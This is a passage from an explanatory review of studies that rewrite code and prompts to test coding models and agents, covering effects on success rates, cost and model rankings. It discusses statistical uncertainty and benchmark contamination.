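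All four models sampled their output at a temperature of 1.0, so a variant's result depends both on how hard that variant is and on luck in the run. With R runs to spend on a task, a researcher could test R variants once each, or fewer variants K times each. If σ² is the variance of the agent's success probability between variants, and ν is the average noise from run to run on a fixed variant, the estimated success rate has variance

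$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

The noise term depends only on the total number of runs, but the variant term grows with K. Repeating a variant gives a better estimate for that variant and no information about the others. Suppose the agent solves half of all variants with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Then σ² is 0.04, ν is 0.17, and 20 runs give these standard errors:

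| Variants | Runs per variant | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 22.0 |

One run per variant is therefore the best design for estimating an average, but the results can't separate σ² from ν. An agent that solves every variant 70% of the time would produce the same data as an agent that always solves 70% of the variants and always fails the rest.

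The choice of tasks also favours the original code, because Mahmud and colleagues used only tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved in their original form. If some versions of a project are easier for Opus than others, the selected tasks will tend to be those with an easy original. The variants would then be slightly harder on average even if the rewriting were neutral. The 20 fresh runs on the original repository prevent one lucky success from inflating the baseline, but they don't remove this bias.

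### Small drops, concentrated in a few tasks

The mean success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on Pro. The other three configurations improved by less than a point each.

Averaged over the models, mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold, lost less than OpenCode. It dropped by 1.34 points on Verified and 1.88 on Pro, while OpenCode dropped by 1.88 and 3.65. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that mini-SWE agent is consistently more robust, but on Verified the gap depends on one model, Qwen, which lost 5.5 points with OpenCode and 0.2 with mini-SWE agent. Without Qwen, the result on Verified would reverse, with an average drop of about 0.7 points for OpenCode and 1.7 for mini-SWE agent. Mini-SWE agent's drop on Pro comes almost entirely from Opus.

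Three of the 26 Pro tasks produced roughly two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop, and one of them fell by 50 points. Other tasks improved, including one from the plotting library seaborn that rose by 55 points when MiniMax worked on the rewritten version with OpenCode.

These individual results are very uncertain. With 20 runs on each side, only a change of about 25 percentage points or more can be told apart from chance. That happened in 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, but with 95% intervals, chance alone could produce up to about 22 such cases. Picking the worst tasks after seeing the results also exaggerates how bad they are. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. The success rate fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79, whereas falls and rises should have been about equally common if the rewriting had no effect.

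### The cost of solving a rewritten task

Even when an agent solves a task in a rewritten repository, the run can cost more. Among successful runs on Verified, the cost of input and output tokens rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. These figures exclude failed runs because a failing agent often keeps going for a long time, but the figures for all runs are similar.

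Agents mostly spent more on each step rather than taking many more steps. The number of steps on Verified never rose by more than 9.9%. Some of the extra cost arises because the rewriting adds code and longer files take more tokens to read, so not all of it is a sign that the agents were confused.

With mini-SWE agent on Verified, Opus instead took about 20% fewer steps on rewritten repositories but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step, so its total cost rose by only 4.0%.

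### What the agents did with the altered code

Mahmud and colleagues read transcripts of 20 runs. They chose most of the runs for large drops, high variance or unusual cost, and found the rest using a language model that flagged failures the rewriting might have caused. The transcripts show how rewriting can cause a failure but not how often it does.

Decoys worked at least once, when Opus searched the Open Library project for a keyword from the problem description and the results included several of the planted strings. In a task from the testing tool pytest, Kimi ran into a failing unit test near a log message that the rewriting had split in two. It wrongly concluded that the split string, not its own edit, had caused the failure, and submitted an incorrect patch.

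Some agents edited the altered code. In qutebrowser, a web browser, Opus worked out that complicated conditions the rewriting had added were always true, and it simplified them as part of its fix. Such edits take effort and make the patch larger, which gives it more chances to break something. In other cases, the agent read altered code several times without mentioning that it was odd.

In one qutebrowser run, MiniMax searched the project's history, found that the latest commit (a saved set of changes) had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version. Mahmud and colleagues had limited the number of decoys because agents in their trials often did this. Such runs mostly measure the agent's performance on the original code, so they make the measured drop smaller. Hiding the rewriting from the project's history would make the test cleaner.

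Rewriting did not cause every erratic result. A task from the forum software NodeBB required a change that broke an existing test, but its description forbade altering any tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus all repeatedly patched the code, ran tests and reread the description.

### Renaming a whole project

Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, which are used within a single function. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also renamed files, classes and functions throughout a project. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, can become `LedgerSuite`. The agent sees only the new names, and a translator restores the original names in its commands before they run on the real project. Three further changes reword the problem description, reorder definitions within files, and rewrite the code near the bug.

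They tested mini-SWE agent on Verified with three differently rewritten versions of each task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Description reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names changed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
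| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance. Rewording the description made almost no difference, although this kind of change caused most of the drop in earlier docstring tests. Renaming also made the agents take many more actions. With all four changes, agents spent more than 80% of the extra actions searching and exploring the project. In a Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

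Chen, Yang and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the models had memorised these projects. When they showed the models parts of the problem descriptions without any code, human experts found that each model recalled task-specific details, such as which files to change, for more than 65% of tasks. They also ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and its pass rate was 17.27% both with and without the rewriting.

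The check on newer tasks is a good idea but too small to settle the question. The 17.27% pass rate represents 19 solved tasks. If the model had lost the same share as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that normal variation could easily hide. New names can also lower the pass rate without any memorisation, because "ledger" is a worse clue than "query" to what a piece of database code does.

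In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) used a language model to suggest informative replacements for about 900 names per task in two Java projects. Further variants changed the control flow and the order of methods. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each attempted 25 tasks, with ten runs per version. Neither agent's average score changed significantly. Claude Code's rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and Codex's stayed within 1.3 points of the original.

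Scores varied by more than that across identical runs, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. The scoring is also more lenient than SWE-bench's because it measures the share of tests passed, so a patch that compiles but misses part of the fix can still score highly. Drăgoi concludes only that the agents are "most likely robust" in practice.

Rewriting can also make a task harder for anyone. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed near-copies of the file that needed fixing beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. The project behaves the same, but a programmer would have to read more of it to find the bug. Across eight models, the average success rate on Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8. Li and colleagues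 designed these changes to test how well agents connect information across files, so the 17-point drop reflects a harder search as well as any sensitivity to the form of the code.

### Does feedback make a system less sensitive?

An agent that runs tests can recover from a mistake that would count as a failure in ReCode. This might explain the small drops in some agent studies, as Drăgoi suggests, but none of these studies ran the same agent without feedback. The closest experiment used a different task.

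In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) studied a system that translates programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. A language model writes the translation, and a compiler and a style checker examine it. A fuzzer then generates many test inputs, runs the C and Rust versions on them, and looks for differences. If any check fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which gets up to five attempts in one run.

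The tests covered 50 C files, 30 of them private automotive code that the models had probably never seen. On the original C code, GPT-4o mini's pass@5 rose from 0.69 with one attempt per run to 0.79 with feedback and up to five attempts. Nearly all of the gain came from the first round of feedback.

They then made 51 kinds of change to the C code and its comments, including typos, renamed variables and swapped loops. Most had little effect. The exception was a change that used a language model to move blocks of code into separate functions. Over random sets of 20 versions, the average pass@5 without feedback was 0.01 lower than for the original code, and with feedback it was about the same.

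That is a difference of half a file out of 50, so it can't show that feedback protects against rewriting. There was hardly any sensitivity to rewriting for feedback to reduce. Pass@5 may also have hidden some of that sensitivity, as the many attempts allowed in the AlphaCode test did. The experiment does show that feedback improves the overall success rate.

Feedback in this system is also unusually good, because the original C program gives the right answer for every input. An agent fixing a bug usually has to write its own test for the new behaviour, and the benchmark's tests run only after it has finished. An agent can also misread the feedback it gets, as Kimi did with the failing test result in the pytest task. A direct experiment would run the same model on original and rewritten versions of the same repositories, with and without permission to run code. If feedback makes the model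 less sensitive to rewriting, the gap between its results on the two versions should be smaller when it can run tests.

### Averages and worst cases

Weiss and colleagues also scored their results by the worst and the best of the 20 versions, and found a wide gap between the two. The worst-case score follows ReCode's Robust Pass. They argue that the worst case is the right measure when nobody can check the output, whereas a system with an automatic checker can try several versions and keep a translation that works. Choosing the best version raised pass@5 by up to 9% over the original code. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the best of 20 versions uses many more than five runs.

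The agent studies report averages, so their drops can't be compared with ReCode's, which use a worst-case rule. That rule penalises run-to-run variation, heavily when there are 20 variants. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time, with or without rewriting, would show no drop in its average but a Robust Drop of 86%.

Robust Drop is also a relative figure, while Mahmud and colleagues report drops in percentage points. ReCode's published results come from much weaker models. Comparing a 6.7-point drop for Opus with a 58% drop for CodeGen-16B-mono is therefore not enough to tell how much more robust the newer system is.

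Mahmud and colleagues' 20 runs on each original repository could serve as the matched baseline for a worst-case score. To learn whether the agent reliably fails on a particular variant, researchers would have to rerun each variant it failed several more times.

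## How much do model rankings change?

People mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, so a drop in every score matters less if the order stays the same. When the rewriting keeps the task the same, models rarely change places in a ranking by pass rate on the rewritten prompts, and most of those that do had similar pass rates on the original prompts. A ranking by size of drop can look very different from a ranking by ability, since the most capable model may not have the smallest drop.

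### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With n models, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. A pair tied in either ranking counts towards neither C nor D. Without ties, identical rankings have a τ of 1 and reversed rankings have a τ of −1. Unrelated rankings have a τ near 0. Nine models form 36 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places and nothing else changes, τ is (35 − 1)/36, or 0.94.

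τ ignores the size of the gaps. A swap between models that are one task apart lowers it as much as a swap between neighbours that are 20 points apart. All the τ values below are calculations from published scores, with models ranked from highest to lowest pass rate and from smallest to largest drop.

### ReCode's nine models

The table shows Wang and colleagues' published docstring results on HumanEval, converted to numbers of tasks where possible. Each model's rank is in brackets, and an equals sign marks a tie.

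| Model | Solved from original prompt | Solved under every variant (RP) | RD (%) | RR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 50 (1) | 21 (1) | 58 (4) | 35 (9) |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 43 (2) | 17 (3) | 60 (5) | 27 (8) |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 38 (3) | 20 (2) | 47 (1) | 21 (7) |
| CodeGen-16B-multi | 32 (4=) | 16 (4) | 50 (2) | 19 (5=) |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 32 (4=) | 12 (5) | 63 (6) | 19 (5=) |
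| InCoder-6B | 25 (6) | 11 (6) | 56 (3) | 16 (4) |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 23 (7) | 8 (7) | 65 (7) | 15 (2=) |
| GPT-J-6B | 20 (8) | 6 (8) | 70 (8) | 11 (1) |
| InCoder-1B | 17 (9) | 4 (9) | 76 (9) | 15 (2=) |

Ranking by RP, the worst-case pass rate, swaps only one pair of models with different original scores, CodeGen-2B-mono and CodeGen-6B-mono, and separates two models that were tied. Ranking by RD, the relative drop, moves the strongest model to fourth and the third-strongest to first. Ranking by RR, the share of tasks whose outcome changes, nearly reverses the list. GPT-J-6B, which solved 20 tasks, comes first, and CodeGen-16B-mono comes last.

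The results are similar for the other families and for MBPP. Each number below is the τ between the ranking by original pass rate and the ranking by one of the three scores.

| Benchmark and family | RP | RD | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, docstring | 0.92 | 0.58 | −0.89 |
| HumanEval, function name | 0.92 | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| HumanEval, syntax | 0.83 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| HumanEval, layout | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.64 |
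| MBPP, docstring | 0.83 | 0.61 | −0.89 |
| MBPP, function name | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| MBPP, syntax | 0.78 | 0.61 | −1.00 |
| MBPP, layout | 0.89 | 0.61 | −0.39 |

In every row, RP puts the models in nearly the same order as the original pass rate, but RD only partly matches that order. For example, for syntax changes on HumanEval, GPT-J-6B had the smallest RD of the nine models but ranked eighth by original pass rate.

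The lowest RP figure, for syntax on MBPP, comes from scores so close to zero that the ranking of the models means little. The best model solved 37 of 974 tasks under every syntax variant, the worst solved 4, and three models tied at 8. Some dead-code variants also contain errors that would make any model fail.

### Little to lose

RR ranks the weakest models first because they start with few solved tasks that they could then fail. GPT-J-6B had solved only 20 tasks, while CodeGen-16B-mono had solved 50. A model that failed every task under every wording would have a perfect RR of zero.

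GPT-J-6B ranked first even though its outcome changed on 18 tasks. The published scores imply that 14 to 16 of these were tasks it no longer solved, or at least 70% of those it had solved before.

This affects one of ReCode's conclusions. Among the models with six billion parameters, CodeGen had a higher RP than InCoder and GPT-J but did worse on RD and RR, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that CodeGen may rely on accidental patterns in its training data. The RR result needs no such explanation, because CodeGen solved more tasks and so had more correct solutions that the rewrites could break. The RD result is mixed, since CodeGen-6B-mono had a smaller RD than InCoder-6B and GPT-J-6B in all four families on MBPP.

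RR doesn't always favour weak models. A model that solves nearly everything has few failures to turn into successes, and it may solve most tasks reliably enough to still pass after a rewording. Akli and colleagues tested ten newer models and found that vaguer wording on HumanEval changed the outcome on 13 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5-mini, the two strongest models, but on 42 for CodeLlama-34B, the second weakest. The τ between the ranking by original pass rate and the ranking by RR was 0.76, compared with −0.89 for ReCode's docstring changes. RR can therefore rank strong models last in one study and first in another, depending on how hard the tasks are for them.

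### Ten newer models

The table ranks the ten models of Akli and colleagues by their HumanEval pass rates, in percent.

| Model | Original | Vaguer words | One requirement removed | Formatting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 (1) | 89.0 (1=) | 86.6 (1) | 93.3 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 (2) | 89.0 (1=) | 86.0 (2) | 95.7 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 (3) | 84.1 (3) | 73.2 (3) | 86.6 (3) |
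| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3 (4) | 75.6 (4) | 67.7 (4) | 81.7 (4) |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6 (5=) | 65.2 (6) | 58.5 (6) | 70.7 (6) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6 (5=) | 60.4 (7) | 57.3 (7) | 68.9 (7) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 (7) | 68.3 (5) | 61.6 (5) | 73.8 (5) |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9 (8) | 54.3 (8) | 51.2 (8) | 62.8 (8) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2 (9) | 45.1 (9) | 42.1 (9) | 50.0 (9) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2 (10) | 29.3 (10) | 29.3 (10) | 37.2 (10) |

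Models change places only if they were within one task of each other on the original prompts. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 started one task apart, as did the larger DeepSeek model and the two just above it. The other five models keep their places in every column. τ is between 0.84 and 0.89, even for the prompts with a requirement removed, which no longer describe the same task.

The two DeepSeek models were one task apart on the original benchmark, but the larger one led by 13 tasks when the prompts used vaguer words. That gap might matter to a user choosing between them.

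Ranking models by relative drop, the share of the original pass rate lost, gives a different order again. With vaguer words, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the smallest drop (1.5%) and DeepSeek-Coder-33B the second smallest (5%). GPT-5-mini ranked first by pass rate but fourth by drop. The τ between the pass-rate and drop rankings is 0.53, close to ReCode's figure for docstrings.

On LiveCodeBench, the ten models kept the same order when prompts had vaguer wording or formatting noise. Removing a requirement only swapped GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Switching benchmarks changed the ranking more than rewording the prompts did. On original prompts, the rank correlation (τ) between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench is 0.80, and StarCoder2-15B drops from eighth to last.

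### How many tasks make a lead?

A ranking of close models on 164 tasks is uncertain before anyone rewrites a prompt. If a benchmark's tasks are a sample of the things a programmer might ask for, a model that passes a share p of N tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

On HumanEval, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 3.5 points at 73%, the average in Akli and colleagues' study. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

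Two models that answer the same tasks can be compared more precisely by looking only at the tasks that one solves and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. A five-task lead gives the strongest evidence of a real difference when the leading model solves everything the other solves plus five more tasks. Even then, five tosses all land the same way 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cut-off. In the same case, a six-task lead would just pass, at 3%.

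So the smallest lead that could be significant is six tasks, or 3.7 points on HumanEval. The lead usually has to be larger, because each model tends to solve some tasks that the other fails. If two models get different results on 30 tasks, one needs a lead of 12 tasks, or about seven points, for the difference to be significant. Thirty is plausible, since vaguer wording alone changed a single model's outcome on 13 to 42 tasks.

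The only swap in ReCode's docstring ranking is between CodeGen-6B-mono and CodeGen-2B-mono. The 6B model led by five tasks on the original prompts and trailed by three under every variant. Neither lead establishes which model is better, so the swap isn't evidence that rewording changed the order.

RP makes close comparisons harder because it brings the scores closer together. On the original prompts, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the docstring table are six tasks or more. Under RP, the largest gap is four tasks, so no two neighbours are clearly separated. MBPP has almost six times as many tasks, so it is better suited to ranking models by RP, as long as its variants are sound.

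This uncertainty applies to programming tasks in general, but the counts show exactly which model solves more of these 164 tasks with greedy decoding.

### Coding agents

In their agent study, Mahmud and colleagues ran four models in two scaffolds on two benchmarks, which gives four rankings by success rate. Rewriting the repositories left the order of the models unchanged in three of them. In the fourth, OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, Qwen 3.6-27B and MiniMax M2.5 swapped places after having been 0.2 points apart. They conclude that a leaderboard would not show the effect of the rewriting.

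The top of these rankings may look more stable than it is, because the study used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved.

The ranking of models by size of drop changed with both the scaffold and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most with OpenCode (5.5 points), while MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop in the study with mini-SWE agent (6.7 points) but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. Kimi K2.5 lost a point or less in three of the four settings and 4.2 points in the other, the most of any model in that setting.

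Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and argue that robustness depends on the model, the scaffold and the codebase together. Qwen, for example, is stable with mini-SWE agent but the least stable of the four models with OpenCode.

Part of the jaggedness is probably noise. With 28 tasks and 20 runs on each side of the comparison, a success rate of about 85% gives the measured drop a standard error of up to two points. That makes drops of 0.5 and 2.7 points hard to tell apart, and four models with the same true drop would rank in a different order each time the study was repeated. Qwen's 5.3-point difference between scaffolds is harder to explain as noise, though an extreme value is more likely to turn up by chance among 16 results. The study is stronger evidence that a small drop measured in one setting doesn't predict a small drop in another than that the jagged frontier is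 a property of the models.

### Rankings that changed because the tasks changed

*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* is often cited for much larger changes. It introduced EvoEval, a set of benchmarks that GPT-4 produced by rewriting HumanEval problems, and it tested 51 models. The paper reports "drastic ranking changes", but these come from five sets of 100 problems that ask for something new:

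- harder versions, with added requirements
- unusual settings, often told as stories
- small changes to what the function must do, such as counting only lowercase vowels
- combinations of two problems
- problems that come with helper functions.

GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions and example tests for these problems, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The average pass rate was 39.4% lower on the five sets than on HumanEval, mainly because of the combined, harder and story-like problems.

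Some models' rankings changed a lot. WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2, two open code models, ranked 10th and 13th on HumanEval, with 73.8% and 70.7%. On the harder problems, WizardCoder ranked fourth with 48%, and Phind tied for 24th with 22%. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 26 problems out of 100. The paper's explanation is that WizardCoder's training data included problems that a model had made progressively more complex, so the harder set resembled its training. This result doesn't show how either model handles a reworded prompt.

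Other reported differences are small. Phind beat WizardCoder on the combined problems by 25 to 20, which the paper links to Phind's training on high-quality programming problems, but a lead of five could be due to chance. The 100 problems in each set come from the first part of HumanEval, where models tend to score higher than on the rest, so a fair comparison of ranks would compute the original scores on the same 100 problems.

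Scores changed far less on EvoEval's two sets that only reword the description. Models trained to follow instructions lost at most 4% of their pass rate on average, while base models gained 0.5% on the longer wording and 2.1% on the shorter one. Changes this small can only reorder models with similar scores. The instruction-trained version of DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved 78.0% of HumanEval and the base version 50.6%, so they would still be more than 20 points apart after average changes.

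### A larger shift in execution and translation

The strongest evidence that equivalent rewrites can reorder models comes from tasks other than code generation. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, gave ten models finished programs and asked them either to predict the output or to translate the code into another language. They changed the programs in five ways:

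- renaming variables `var1`, `var2` and so on
- renaming variables with random strings
- replacing a constant with a sum, such as `7 - 2` for 5
- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- adding an expression that is always true to a condition.

They also tested three combinations of these changes. They didn't try to make the code look natural, because they consider naturalness too subjective to measure and less important than whether a model understands what the code does.

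The table gives the τ between model rankings before and after rewriting on two of the four benchmarks, CRUXEval for predicting outputs and CodeNet for translation.

| Change | CRUXEval | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered variable names | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Random variable names | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Constants as sums | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Loops switched | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Conditions extended | 0.91 | 0.87 |
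| Loops, constants and random names | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Conditions, constants and numbered names | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Conditions, loops and constants | 0.91 | 0.78 |

On CodeNet, combined changes shifted model rankings more than any single change did. Guan and colleagues highlight three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. On the original programs, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 92.7%, the 14-billion model 86.3% and the 7-billion model 84.1%. When conditions, constants and names were changed, the order reversed, with the 7-billion model at 73.6%, the 14-billion model at 69.9% and the 32-billion model at 63.7%. When loops, constants and names were changed, the 14-billion model moved ahead of the 32-billion model, 58.9% to 58.2%.

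Not every program contains a loop, a condition and a constant, so the combined changes apply to only some of the 200 programs. The published scores of 58.9% and 58.2% are consistent with 56 programs and five answers per program. On that count, the lead is 165 correct answers to 163 out of 280, which is no evidence that the order changed.

The full reversal is more convincing, though its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 93 programs. The largest model led the smallest by 8.6 points on the original code but trailed it by about ten on the rewritten code. The smallest model's lead is 1.5 standard errors if the five answers to a program tend to succeed or fail together, which isn't enough to show that it is better on rewritten code. But the total swing of more than 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

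The rewriting may still not be the cause, because Guan and colleagues compare scores on the 93 rewritten programs with scores on all 200 originals. Those 93 programs could have suited the smaller models better even before the rewriting. Scoring their original versions separately would settle this without new runs.

The same problem affects TransCoder, another of their translation benchmarks. Switching loops there reordered the models much more than any single change did on CRUXEval or CodeNet, with a τ of only 0.49. DeepSeek V3 fell from first to fifth, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from sixth to third and its pass rate went up from 72.6% to 77.8%. A rewritten loop is unlikely to make a program easier to translate, so the 349 of 568 programs that could be changed may have been easier for some models than the other programs.

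Guan and colleagues attribute the changes in rank partly to contamination, since CodeNet was public before Qwen2.5-Coder's developers had finished collecting training data. To test the effect of contamination, they trained a small Qwen model on CRUXEval itself. Its score on the original benchmark roughly tripled, but the training made almost no difference on programs with changed loops, constants and names. A model that had memorised a benchmark would therefore lose its advantage after rewriting, and the new ranking would be more accurate. It is unknown whether this happened to the Qwen models on CodeNet, because the experiment did not test which models had memorised the programs.
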